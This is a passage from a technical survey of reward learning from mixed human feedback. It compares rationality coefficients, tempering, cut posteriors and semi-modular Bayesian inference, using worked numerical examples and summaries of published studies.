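But these results concern a single source. With two sources, the Gaussian example gives an exact condition for the asymmetry. Let A be the expected squared error of the trusted average and B that of the suspect average, including its offset. If the designer sets the weight to t times its best value, the mean squared error is

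A · (1 + t²A/B) / (1 + tA/B)².

Comparing this with the error at 1/t shows that overshooting the best weight by some factor is worse than undershooting it by the same factor exactly when B is larger than A. With an offset of 1, B is 1.02 and A is 0.16, so undershooting is safer. With an offset of 0.1, B is only 0.03. Multiplying the best weight by 1.5 then gives an error of 0.0257, dividing it by 1.5 gives 0.0260, and dropping the source gives 0.16. Overshooting and undershooting by the same factor give equal errors at an offset of about 0.37. It is therefore better to err toward a low η only if the suspect source is the worse of the two.

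The asymmetry between underestimating and overestimating β depends on the amount of data. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) simulated demonstrators at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and fitted each with all four values of β. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one. With up to 15 demonstrations, the correct β mattered more, but a slight underestimate was still better than an overestimate.

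### Why a low β does not remove a bias

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. A myopic person undervalues later rewards, a person with an extremal bias attends to the most intense moment, and an optimist overrates the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias, though often not to the level of a learner given an exact model of the bias. When the person had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the exact model.

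Fitting β did not help with optimism. The best β varied widely from one reward to another, so a value calibrated on known rewards did not work for the unknown one. Under the strongest optimism, the person's behaviour was about equally far from the predictions of every candidate reward, so the data could not identify the true one.

A low β treats a steady bias as noise. At any β above zero, the model predicts that Alice will eat the better dish on more than half of days. If she eats cake on 80% of days, only a reward that favours cake can fit her choices in the long run, and with a lower β the learner just needs more meals to reach that conclusion. Suppose that toast is either one unit better than cake or one unit worse. Alice's 20 statements favour toast by 12 units of log odds. At β = 0.1, a year of meals favours cake by 21.9, so the learner still ends up at odds of about 20,000 to 1 for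 cake.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a language model. They paired sound answers with answers that reflected a cognitive bias, such as relying too heavily on the first number mentioned. They marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train the language model. On their larger data set, the language model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before training and about 1.7% afterwards, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. A neural reward model can rescale its outputs, so lowering β for every comparison may do little more than change the scale of the rewards.

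Their own method sets β separately for each comparison. A second language model estimates the probability that the person's choice reflects a bias, and the learner lowers β as that probability rises. The trained model gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time. For types of bias that the second model recognised more than 85% of the time, the rate of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. Where the second model was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The method therefore depends on outside information about which of the person's choices to doubt.

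### Choosing which questions to ask

A learner that can choose its next question also uses β to predict which question will get the most informative answer. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback from a highly rational person, but comparisons were more informative from a noisy one. A noisy demonstrator has many behaviours to choose from and often picks one that reveals little about the reward. In a comparison, the learner can select two options that both matter.

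In one experiment, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. A default of 1 for all three therefore overrated demonstrations and underrated comparisons, and using the correct β was particularly important when choosing questions. In another experiment, the default of 10 was too high for every type, and the correct β mattered more for interpreting the answers.

Tempering does not provide a rule for choosing questions, because a likelihood raised to a power is no longer a probability distribution over answers. The designer could use the original model to predict answers and apply the power only when updating the belief, but the learner would then expect reliable answers from the suspect source and might keep questioning it.

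Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. Demonstrations were difficult because people had to steer at six steps per second and kept sliding if they did not press a key. For each reward, the learner fitted β using the other four. Fitting β reduced regret when the learner used demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when it chose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference when the learner used only comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials are not fully independent because they came from seven people. The method also requires people to adopt an assigned reward during calibration, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult outside the laboratory.

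### Inferring β together with the reward

Calibration is unnecessary if the learner treats β as another unknown. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) keep a joint belief over w and β and update it with each piece of feedback. They fix the length of w at one so that values of β are comparable between candidate rewards.

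They interpret β as the learner's confidence that it understands the feedback. If some reward explains what the person did, the posterior favours that reward and a high β. If none does, a high β makes the behaviour very improbable under every candidate, so the posterior moves towards β = 0. At β = 0, every reward predicts the same behaviour, so the belief about w returns to the prior. The learner therefore discounts feedback it can't explain, and no designer has to set a weight.

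Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct reward with a high β. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the robot's belief spread over all the rewards at the lowest values of β.

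For physical corrections, joint inference was too slow to run while the arm was moving. The robot instead compared each push with the smallest push that would have changed the features it knew about by the same amount. A much larger push suggested the person was trying to change something else, so the robot learned less from it. In a study with another 12 participants, this method reduced regret compared with a fixed β when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and made no significant difference when it had the feature.

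The method fails when a wrong reward explains the feedback well. When the person was in a different position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. Alice's meals raise the same problem, because a reward that favours cake explains them perfectly.

Adding her statements does not solve the problem. Suppose β is fixed at 1 for the statements and inferred for the meals, and one dish is better than the other by one unit. If toast is better, the learner's best fit sets the meals' β to zero, which treats a year of meals as coin flips. If cake is better, the learner can set β to 1.39 and match the meals exactly, although it then fits the 20 statements less well. The second explanation fits better overall by a factor of more than 10²⁵. Joint inference therefore favors the explanation that fits the larger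 data set, even though the designer trusts the smaller one. Calibration would lead to the opposite result if Alice were known to prefer toast, since the best β for her meals would then be zero. But the calibration data would have to include tempting food, because her flight bookings contain no information about cake.

### Rationality coefficients in 2026

Much recent work still takes β as given. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses one symbol β for demonstrations, comparisons, stops and corrections. Bajgar and colleagues note that most current Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations require the designer to specify β, and their main experiments use the true value. Baur and colleagues give simulated demonstrations and comparisons separate coefficients.

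*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how to learn a reward in one environment and use it in another. It treats the demonstrator's temperature, 1/β, as known and sets it to 1 by measuring rewards in units of that temperature. This loses nothing with one source of feedback. With a second source, the designer would still need to know the ratio of the two temperatures, and an error in that ratio would distort the learned trade-offs in the same way as Alice's exchange rate.

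Other work varies β between features as well as between sources. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model the probability of a demonstration as

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(ξ)),

where βᵢ measures how carefully the person attended to feature i. A robot looks for features that vary widely across the first demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. Both sets inform the same w. For the first set, the learner uses a low βᵢ on the neglected features and a high one on the rest, and for the second set it does the reverse. Merker and colleagues chose the high and low values by tuning on simulated feedback, so these values are not estimates for any particular person.

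In a study with 12 participants, the extra demonstrations raised the robot's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.021 when the learner used separate coefficients and lowered it by 0.017 when the learner treated all the demonstrations alike. The gain is small, but the result shows that the choice of coefficients can determine whether extra feedback helps or hurts.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, replaces the second set of demonstrations with comparisons. The learner keeps what the demonstrations revealed about the features people handled well, discards what they implied about the features people neglected, and uses comparisons to learn about those instead. In simulation, this did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the learner could ask only a few questions.

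With a coefficient for each feature, a designer can doubt what Alice's meals show about sugar and still use them as evidence about price. A single power does not allow this. But setting the sugar coefficient to zero assumes that sugar had no effect on what she ate. If the sweet dishes on her menu are also the cheap ones, the learner will infer that she eats cake to save money.

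## Cutting the suspect source off from the reward

Tempering and a lower β both leave the suspect source some influence on the inferred reward, so at any fixed setting, enough observations of Alice's meals will outweigh her statements. With a cut, the learner infers the reward from the trusted data alone and uses the suspect data only to learn that source's own parameters, θ.

### The factor that a cut drops

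The full posterior is a product of two factors:

p(w, θ | Z, Y) = p(w | Z, Y) · p(θ | Y, w).

The first factor is the belief about the reward given all the data. The second is the belief about θ that would be right if the reward were w. It does not depend on Z, because the trusted data add nothing about θ once the learner knows w. The cut posterior keeps the second factor and changes the first:

p_cut(w, θ) = p(w | Z) · p(θ | Y, w).

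Bayes' rule links the two versions of the first factor:

p(w | Z, Y) ∝ p(w | Z) · p(Y | w), where p(Y | w) = ∫ p(Y | w, θ) p(θ | w) dθ.

The term p(Y | w) is the probability of the suspect data under reward w, averaged over the prior for θ. Nott and colleagues call it the feedback term, and a cut drops it. The suspect data then cannot change the belief about w, but uncertainty about w still carries over to θ because the learner averages p(θ | Y, w) over p(w | Z).

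The result is not the posterior of the original model, but it stays as close to that posterior as the cut allows. Song, Pramanik and Datta (2025), in *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data*, cite a proof of this. Among all distributions whose belief about the reward is p(w | Z), the cut posterior has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the full posterior. It also fits the generalized-Bayes formula. Tan, Nott and Frazier (2025), in *Optimization-centric Cutting Feedback for Semiparametric Models*, credit Carmona and Nicholls with finding the loss that produces it:

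ℓ(w, θ) = −log p(Z | w) − log p(Y | w, θ) + log p(Y | w).

The first two terms alone would give the full posterior. The third cancels any advantage a reward gains by making the suspect data more probable.

### From a software feature to a definition

Statisticians used cuts for years before anyone defined them precisely. According to Tan and colleagues, early users modified the sampling programs that fit Bayesian models so that some updates ignored a doubtful term, which made the effect of a cut hard to understand. *Better together?* (2017) notes that the program WinBUGS has a built-in cut function. The paper also lists applications, including 2009 work by Lunn and colleagues on drug concentrations in the body and the effects they produce. In that field, a cut keeps a doubtful model of the effects from distorting the estimated concentrations.

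In *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models*, Bayarri, Berger and Liu (2009) warned that Bayes' theorem can give information from a flawed model too much influence over what an analyst learns from other sources. Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, then analysed the cut for two modules, one for each data source, and found a fault in the software's sampling method.

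Nott and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a cut with a simulation based on an example from Bayarri and colleagues. They estimated the noise in each of 100 groups of ten measurements, treating the spread within each group as trusted evidence and the group averages as suspect. The averages were suspect because the model assumed that the groups' true means followed a bell curve around zero, and one group's true mean was about seven standard deviations from zero. The full posterior could partly account for that group's average by overstating the group's noise. Over 100 simulated data sets, the cut posterior estimated the noise more accurately than the full posterior.

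### When cutting means discarding

If the suspect source has no parameters of its own, cutting it means discarding it. The factor p(θ | Y, w) disappears, leaving only p(w | Z). This happens when the source is modeled as noisy choice with a fixed β, because the model's only unknown is w.

*A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (Liu and Goudie, 2024) gives an epidemiological example that shows how a cut can discard data by mistake. A large main study has only a rough measure of each person's exposure to a hazard, while a small, careful validation study has both the rough measure and the true exposure. If the analyst treats the main study as the trusted source, the cut discards the validation data, because every parameter of the validation study also appears in the main study's model. If the analyst trusts the validation study instead, the validation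 data determine how the rough measure relates to true exposure, and the analyst can still use the main study to estimate the effect on health.

For a cut to do more than delete the suspect data, the designer therefore has to give the suspect source its own parameters, such as an unknown β, a bias, or a switch between reliable and random behaviour. The cut posterior then includes an estimate of how reliable or biased the source is. Because the suspect data can't affect the reward estimate, the source can't look reliable merely because the reward was adjusted to fit its data.

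### Toast and cake

In a small version of Alice's case, she prefers either toast or cake, with equal prior probability. The learner has three trusted comparisons, each right with probability 0.7, and all three favour toast. It has also seen ten meals, nine of them cake. Her meals are either reliable, each matching her preference with probability 0.8, or random, and these two possibilities also have equal prior probability.

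The comparisons have probability 0.7³ = 0.343 if she prefers toast and 0.3³ = 0.027 if she prefers cake. On this evidence alone, the probability that she prefers toast is 0.93.

The ten meals have a probability of about 0.0000004 if they are reliable and she prefers toast, 0.027 if they are reliable and she prefers cake, and 0.001 if they are random. Averaging over reliable and random gives a feedback term of 0.00049 for toast and 0.0139 for cake. The meals favour cake by 28 to 1, which outweighs the 13 to 1 odds for toast from the comparisons.

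| Alice prefers | Her meals are | Full posterior | Cut posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | Reliable | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Toast | Random | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Cake | Reliable | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Cake | Random | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The full posterior assigns a probability of 0.31 to a preference for toast and 0.67 to the meals being reliable. The meals look reliable because they match a preference for cake, and that preference looks likely because the meals look reliable.

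The cut breaks this circle by keeping the probability that she prefers toast at 0.93. The learner then computes the probability that the meals are reliable under each preference, which is 0.0004 if she prefers toast and 0.96 if she prefers cake. The weighted average is 0.07. Discarding the meals would also leave toast at 0.93, but it would leave the probability that the meals are reliable at 0.5. The lower probability under the cut gives the learner a reason to stop relying on the meals, or to find out why they differ from what she says.

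Suppose Alice eats ten more meals in the same proportions. The full posterior for toast falls to 0.02, while the cut posterior stays at 0.93. The reliability estimate barely changes. It cannot rise much above 0.07, the probability of cake given her comparisons, and only more comparisons can change that limit.

A cut also corrects the failure of joint inference over β and the reward, which treated a year of meals as reliable evidence that Alice preferred cake. Under a cut, her 20 statements favour toast by about 160,000 to 1. Given that preference and a flat prior over non-negative β, the meals give a β of about 0.01.

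This protection depends on trusting the right source. If the meals are the better evidence, the learner will still treat them as random behaviour, however many it sees. The reliability estimate also depends on which explanations the model allows. In the small example, the cut posterior gives a probability of only 0.52 that her next meal will be cake, although nine of her last ten were. The model allows her choices to be only "reliable" or "random", and neither describes someone who prefers toast but usually gives in to cake.

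### A source with an unknown bias

Bayarri and colleagues give an example, retold by Tan and colleagues, with a small sample from a reliable source and a large sample from a biased one. The reliable measurements average w, and the biased ones average w + b. Bayarri and colleagues showed that adding the large sample does harm if the prior for b is wrong, and does not help even if the prior is right.

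The earlier Gaussian example has the same form, with a true w of 0 and a true bias b of 1. The trusted average has a variance of 0.16 and the suspect average has a variance of 0.02. Suppose the designer expects little bias and gives b a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two averages come out at exactly 0 and 1. The full posterior divides this gap between error in the trusted average, bias, and noise in the suspect average, in proportion to their assumed variances of 0.16, 0.01 and 0.02. This gives estimates of 0.84 for w and 0.05 for b. With a cut, the estimates are 0 for w and 0.33 for b. The bad prior still makes the estimated bias too small, but this error no longer affects the reward estimate.

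If the designer instead gives b a suitable prior standard deviation of 1, the full posterior improves on the trusted data alone by the same small margin as the best tempering weight did, so the large sample barely helps. If the typical bias is only 0.1 and the prior reflects this, the improvement is large, and a cut gives it up. If the prior for b is completely flat, the feedback term is the same for every w, so the full posterior equals the cut posterior. For this source, a cut therefore has the same effect on the reward as assuming that the bias could be of any size.

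A cut doesn't protect the reward from a bad prior on w. Tan and colleagues simulated the biased-source problem with misleading priors on both w and b, and the ordinary cut posterior was badly wrong. Their remedy replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalizes moving away from the prior, with the related Rényi divergence. In reward learning, the prior on w matters most when the trusted source has given only a few answers.

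### Why leaving out a term can give the wrong answer

The toast and cake example has only four combinations, so the learner can calculate each probability directly. For larger problems, statisticians use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which generates a long sequence of values whose frequencies match the target distribution. One version, the Gibbs sampler, alternates between two steps. With independent priors for w and θ, they are:

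1. Draw w from the distribution proportional to p(w) · p(Z | w) · p(Y | w, θ), using the current θ.
2. Draw θ from the distribution proportional to p(θ) · p(Y | w, θ), using the new w.

An obvious way to make a cut is to leave p(Y | w, θ) out of the first step. This works if the learner can draw exactly from p(w | Z) in the first step and from p(θ | Y, w) in the second.

But exact draws are rarely possible, so samplers usually replace the second step with a Metropolis step, which proposes a change to the current θ and accepts or rejects it based on how well the new value fits. A single Metropolis step usually moves θ only part of the way towards p(θ | Y, w). In an ordinary sampler, small moves only slow the process down, because the first step takes the current θ into account and both steps preserve the same joint distribution. With the term left out, the first step ignores θ, so the Metropolis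 step for each new w starts from a θ left over from the previous w. Plummer showed that this is why the algorithm in OpenBUGS, a related program, does not converge to a well-defined distribution. Nott and colleagues add that the sampler's long-run result depends on which changes it proposes.

The error can be large even in Alice's small example. Suppose the first step draws toast with probability 0.93 and cake with probability 0.07, and the second step sometimes proposes a switch between "reliable" and "random". When the sampler has drawn cake, it should label the meals reliable 96% of the time. It instead does so 99.7% of the time if it proposes a switch at every step, 54% if it proposes one at half the steps, and 17% if it proposes one at a tenth of the steps. These are long-run frequencies, so running the sampler for longer does not help. The error would also be easy to miss, because the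 overall probability that the meals are reliable is 0.073 in all three cases, close to the correct value of 0.071.

Sampling w and θ together from the cut posterior is usually impossible too, because the cut posterior's formula divides by the feedback term p(Y | w). That term is an average over every possible θ and is rarely computable.

### Nested sampling and a neural alternative

Nested sampling avoids both problems. The learner draws many values of w from p(w | Z). For each one, it runs a chain for θ with that w held fixed, waits for the chain to settle, and keeps one value of θ. Since w is fixed within each chain, the learner doesn't need the feedback term.

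The disadvantage is the amount of computation. With 1,000 values of w and 2,000 steps in each inner chain, the learner takes two million steps to obtain 1,000 samples, although the chains can run in parallel. Plummer also proposed a remedy called tempered transitions, which moves from the old w to the new one in small stages so that θ can adjust along the way.

Much reward learning would not need nested chains, because θ is often a single β. The learner can then calculate p(Y | w, β) at, say, 50 values of β for each sampled w. The amount of computation becomes a serious problem when θ has many components, as in a neural network that models a person's errors.

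For such cases, Song and colleagues' method, NeVI-Cut, replaces the inner chains with one neural network. The network takes a value of w and some random noise, and turns them into a value of θ. Training has four steps:

1. Take samples w₁, …, w_N from the trusted stage.
2. For each wᵢ, draw fresh noise and let the network turn it into a value θᵢ.
3. Calculate the average of log q(θᵢ | wᵢ) − log p(Y | wᵢ, θᵢ) − log p(θᵢ | wᵢ), where q is the distribution of the network's outputs.
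4. Adjust the network to lower this average, and repeat from the second step.

The average in the third step estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's distribution and p(θ | Y, wᵢ), except that it omits log p(Y | wᵢ), the logarithm of the feedback term. That logarithm doesn't depend on the network, so leaving it out doesn't affect training.

NeVI-Cut needs only samples of w from the trusted stage. Earlier variational methods (which fit an approximate distribution by optimization), including neural ones, also needed either the trusted data and their model or an approximation fitted to them. Song and colleagues point out that such data may be private or come from a process too complex to share. In reward learning, one group could publish samples of w without releasing people's answers, and another group could use those samples to study its own suspect feedback.

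Song and colleagues prove that the approximation approaches the true cut posterior as the network becomes more flexible and the number of samples grows. They tested the method on four real data sets from global health, disease mapping and linguistics. The published samples still have to represent p(w | Z) well, because the second stage has no trusted data to correct them.

### Cuts with three or more sources

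Liu and Goudie extend the cut to any number of sources. They define a module as a set of data together with the parameters and other variables needed for ordinary Bayesian inference from it. The designer ranks the data sets by reliability, and the structure of the model determines which rankings are possible. Each module then learns only the parameters that no module above it has already learned, and treats the rest as given. With a trusted source Z and two suspect sources Y₁ and Y₂, in that order, the cut posterior is

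p(w | Z) · p(θ₁ | Y₁, w) · p(θ₂ | Y₂, w, θ₁).

Suppose a designer trusts comparisons most, then physical corrections, then demonstrations. If the corrections and demonstrations both depend on how clumsy the person is with a robot arm, the learner estimates clumsiness from the corrections and uses that estimate to interpret the demonstrations. If the corrections and demonstrations share only w, it makes no difference which of the two the designer trusts more, because the comparisons have already determined the learner's belief about w.

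The same rule allows a cut to treat the components of w differently. Suppose that all of Alice's statements compare dishes at the same price, so the price weight does not appear in their likelihood. If the priors for the two weights are independent, the price weight belongs to the meals' module along with θ, and the cut posterior is

p(w_sugar | Z) · p(w_price, θ | Y, w_sugar).

The learner now keeps the meals from influencing the sugar weight but still uses them to learn how much Alice minds spending money. Raising the meals' likelihood to a single power cannot do this. Neither can a cut that treats w as one block, because it would leave the price weight at its prior.

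If even one statement involves a difference in price, though, the price weight belongs to the trusted module, and the meals can't inform it at all. If none does, the price weight is learned from the meals, and an error in the model of the meals can distort it. Suppose cake is $2 cheaper than toast, Alice states a preference for toast 80% of the time, and she eats cake on 80% of days. With β fixed at 1, the statements put toast 1.39 units ahead. To explain the meals, the $2 saving has to be worth 2.77 units, so the learner infers that a single dollar matters to Alice as much as the difference between toast and cake.

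Liu and Goudie also describe a cut within one module, which prevents the data from changing a chosen parameter's prior. In their example, a model traces human salmonella infections to different foods. The expected number of cases depends on products of four quantities, which can't be separated using the case counts alone. The analysis estimates the share of each salmonella type from separate tests of food, and takes people's exposure to each food from its prior alone. In reward learning, β and w are similarly hard to separate. A designer could calibrate β as Ghosal and colleagues did, then use this cut to prevent the suspect data from changing it.

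A cut stops errors from passing up the ranking, but they can still pass down it. In another example, Liu and Goudie split a series of measurements over time into one module per time point, using a model that is wrong about how each period affects the next. With a cut after every period, the bias is about zero on average over the possible values of the model's input variables, which standard Bayesian inference does not guarantee. For any particular inputs, however, errors in one period's estimates still carry over to the next.

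### Learning in stages without a cut

A learner can process its sources in stages without cutting anything. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced a method called DemPref, in which a robot first learns from demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, developed it further. The belief based on demonstrations serves as the prior for the comparisons, so the final posterior is

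p(w | demonstrations, answers) ∝ p(w) · P(demonstrations | w) · P(answers | w).

This is an ordinary product, so the order of the factors does not affect the posterior. Starting with demonstrations therefore does not discount them.

The order does affect which questions the robot asks. Bıyık and colleagues prove that if the robot chooses the most informative questions, it can expect to learn at least as much by seeing the demonstrations first as by seeing them last. They simulated 100 random rewards in each of four tasks, with one demonstration and 15 questions. The learned reward was consistently closer to the true one when the demonstration came first, but the differences were small. Omitting the demonstration made a much larger difference, especially during the early questions.

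DemPref discounts demonstrations through β, which defaults to 0.02, while the standard model of comparisons uses the equivalent of 1. Bıyık and colleagues raised β to 0.2 for the test of ordering, in which the demonstration was free of human error. Their formula for the belief after the demonstrations omits the sum over the other trajectories a person could have performed, leaving exp(β w · f(ξ)) for each demonstration. Without that sum, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.02 is exactly the same as tempering with η = 0.1.

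Neither the staging nor the low β fully protected the robot from poor demonstrations. In a simulated reaching task, the robot learned more slowly from three demonstrations than from one. Both papers attribute this to the task being hard to demonstrate well, since several poor demonstrations can concentrate the robot's belief further from the true reward.

Palan and colleagues also tested a version that lets the person overrule a demonstration. The robot replays the demonstration alongside newly generated trajectories and asks the person to rank them all. In a driving simulation that began with a poor demonstration, this version learned as much from ten questions as the standard version did from far more than 25. The advantage was smaller when the first demonstration was good.

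Cutting the demonstrations off from the reward would prevent the harm from poor ones but also lose the benefit of good ones. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, the simulated robot learned as much as it did from 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. A full cut would therefore require 10 to 25 more comparisons, though a partial cut might need fewer. Even under a full cut, the robot could use the demonstrations to choose which comparisons to ask about and then leave the demonstrations out of its final belief about the reward, because the reason for asking about a comparison does not change how the answer depends on w.

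## Letting the suspect source have partial influence

A cut keeps the suspect source's errors out of the learned reward, but also discards whatever the source gets right. Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, describe the choice as a tradeoff between bias and variance. If the suspect model is badly wrong, the full posterior concentrates on a wrong value and the cut is clearly better. If the model is only slightly wrong, the full posterior is slightly biased but may be much narrower. They study errors about as small as the statistical noise, where the usual model tests can't reliably show which posterior is more accurate. They also prove that a compromise between the two posteriors can beat the cut on average.

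Semi-modular inference is one such compromise. A weight η between 0 and 1 sets how much the suspect source contributes to the reward estimate, and the learner still estimates the source's own parameters from all of that source's data.

### Two stages and a throwaway copy

The method in *Semi-Modular Inference* uses the suspect data twice, so it needs two versions of the suspect source's parameters: θ itself and a copy, θ̃, with the same prior. In the first stage, the learner infers the reward and the copy together, with the suspect likelihood raised to the power η:

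p_η(w, θ̃ | Z, Y) ∝ p(w, θ̃) · p(Z | w) · p(Y | w, θ̃)^η.

In the second stage, it discards the copy and learns θ from the suspect data at full weight, taking each value of w as given. The semi-modular posterior is

p_smi(w, θ) = p_η(w | Z, Y) · p(θ | Y, w),

where p_η(w | Z, Y) is the first-stage belief about w after averaging over θ̃.

At η = 0 the suspect likelihood becomes 1, so the first factor is p(w | Z) and the product is the cut posterior. At η = 1 the first factor is p(w | Z, Y) and the product is the full posterior.

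Carmona and Nicholls draw samples with an extended version of the nested scheme for cuts:

1. Run any standard sampler on the first-stage distribution to get pairs of w and θ̃.
2. Keep the values of w and throw away the copies.
3. For each w, run a separate chain for θ with w held fixed and the suspect likelihood at full weight.
4. When that chain has settled, keep its last θ and pair it with w.

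They used inner chains of 500 steps for their two real data sets. They estimate that trying about 20 values of η on separate machines would take roughly ten times as long as one ordinary Bayesian analysis.

### Toast and cake at half weight

In the small version of Alice's case, three comparisons favour toast, nine of ten meals were cake, and her meals are either reliable or random. At η = 0.5, the learner takes the square root of the meals' likelihood in each case. This gives 0.0006 if they are reliable and she prefers toast, 0.164 if they are reliable and she prefers cake, and 0.031 if they are random. Averaged over the reliable and random cases, the meals favour cake by 6 to 1 instead of 28 to 1. The comparisons favour toast by 13 to 1, so combining them with the meals gives a probability of 0.67 that she prefers toast.

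The second stage uses the meals at full weight. The probability that they are reliable is 0.0004 if she prefers toast and 0.96 if she prefers cake, for a weighted average of 0.31.

| η | Alice prefers toast | Meals are reliable (second stage) | Meals are reliable (discarded copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
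| 1 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last column shows why the learner discards the copy. At a low weight, the meals barely move the copy from its prior of 0.50. The second-stage estimate rises steadily with η because only the belief about cake changes.

With any fixed power, enough meals outweigh the comparisons. At η = 0.5, the probability of toast falls to 0.31 after 20 meals in the same proportions and to 0.02 after 40.

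### When the second stage matters

The second stage has no effect on the belief about the reward. For any given w, the probabilities in p(θ | Y, w) add up to one, so summing over θ leaves the first-stage belief about w unchanged. A learner that only needs a reward to act on can stop after the first stage and avoid the nested chains. Carmona and Nicholls give the same advice for cases where only the shared parameter is of interest. Such a learner is just tempering the suspect source, so a large amount of suspect data can still dominate its belief about the reward.

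The second stage is useful when someone wants to know about the source itself. A designer might want to predict what Alice will eat, or decide whether recording her meals is worth the trouble.

An archaeological example from the same paper tests whether settlement size had a negative effect on manuring in early Mesopotamian cities. The level of manuring was unknown for roughly half the observations. The suspect part of the model was the formula linking manuring to settlement size, which contains the effect being tested. Under a cut, the odds of a negative effect were 5.5 to 1. At η = 0.82, the weight with the best predictive score, they were 117 to 1. According to Carmona and Nicholls, the cut gives a weaker result because the analysis fills in the missing levels less accurately without the link to settlement size, and this noise shrinks the estimated effect towards zero. But the stronger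 result relies on the suspect formula to fill in those levels, so it is convincing only if the formula is roughly right.

### A simulation with a biased source

Carmona and Nicholls also tested the method on a small reliable sample combined with a large biased one. They used the same numbers as the earlier Gaussian example, with 25 trusted observations, 50 suspect ones, a true w of 0 and a true offset b of 1. This time the learner allows for an offset, but its prior for b is too optimistic about the size of the bias. The prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

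They generated 1,000 data sets and chose η for each by its expected log predictive density, the average log probability that the fitted model gives to new data. They could calculate this score because they knew the true distribution. The chosen weight was strictly between 0 and 1 in 36% of the data sets. It gave a smaller squared error for w than the cut did in 46% of all the data sets, the same error in 53.8% and a larger one in 0.2%. The cut beat the full posterior in 61.7%. On average, the best intermediate weights beat both the cut and the full posterior at predicting new data and at estimating w and b. The comparison with the cut would probably be less one-sided for a designer who has to estimate the score from data.

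We can calculate the expected squared errors of the posterior means by hand. At weight η, the learner treats the suspect average as a measurement of w with variance 0.25 + 0.02/η, where 0.25 is the prior variance of the offset and 0.02/η is the sampling variance of the average, inflated by tempering.

| η | Average estimate of w | Squared error for w | Average estimate of b | Squared error for b |
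|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cut) | 0 | 0.160 | 0.93 | 0.160 |
| 0.026 | 0.14 | 0.138 | 0.80 | 0.155 |
| 1 (full) | 0.37 | 0.204 | 0.58 | 0.236 |

The estimates of the offset b come from the second stage. At η = 0.026, the first-stage estimates, which are discarded, average only 0.21 because the first stage gives the suspect data so little weight.

Whether the cut or the full posterior has the lower error depends on how error is measured. The supplement to *Semi-Modular Inference* adds the posterior variance to the squared error, which rewards a narrow posterior. By that measure, the average error is 0.320 for the cut, 0.305 for the full posterior and 0.271 for the best weight, which is now about 0.053. The cut has the lower error in more data sets than the full posterior, but it loses by a larger margin when the trusted average happens to land far from the truth.

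### Why full Bayes loses although it models the bias

The full posterior allows for an offset, but it is based on a typical offset of 0.5 when the true offset is 1. It therefore assigns the suspect average a variance of 0.27, although the average's expected squared error as an estimate of w is 1.02. This gives the suspect average 37% of the weight in the estimate, when the best share is 14%.

More suspect data would not correct the prior, because the suspect observations depend only on the sum w + b. Separating w from b requires trusted data, and there are only 25 trusted observations.

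Tempering makes up for the missing variance. If τ is the prior standard deviation of the offset and d its true size, the learner's variance for the suspect average is τ² + σ²/(ηm), and it should be d² + σ²/m. Setting these equal gives

η* = σ² / (σ² + m · (d² − τ²)).

When τ = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula for a model with no offset. When τ = d, η* = 1, so a learner with a suitable prior has no reason to temper. When τ > d, the learner is already too cautious, and η = 1 is still the best weight between 0 and 1.

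The weight η again has to fall as suspect data accumulate. With 5,000 suspect observations and η still at 0.026, the squared error for w rises to 0.208, about the same as under the full posterior with 50 suspect observations. More suspect data would raise the error only to about 0.212, because the learner's variance for the suspect average can't fall below the prior variance of the offset.

### Updating in batches

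A learner that gets feedback over many months should reach the same belief whether it updates every day or all at once. Statisticians call this order coherence. The generalized-Bayes argument of Bissiri and colleagues guarantees order coherence when the loss for two batches of data is the sum of their separate losses. The cut and semi-modular losses don't add up this way, because both contain log p(Y | w), the logarithm of the feedback term.

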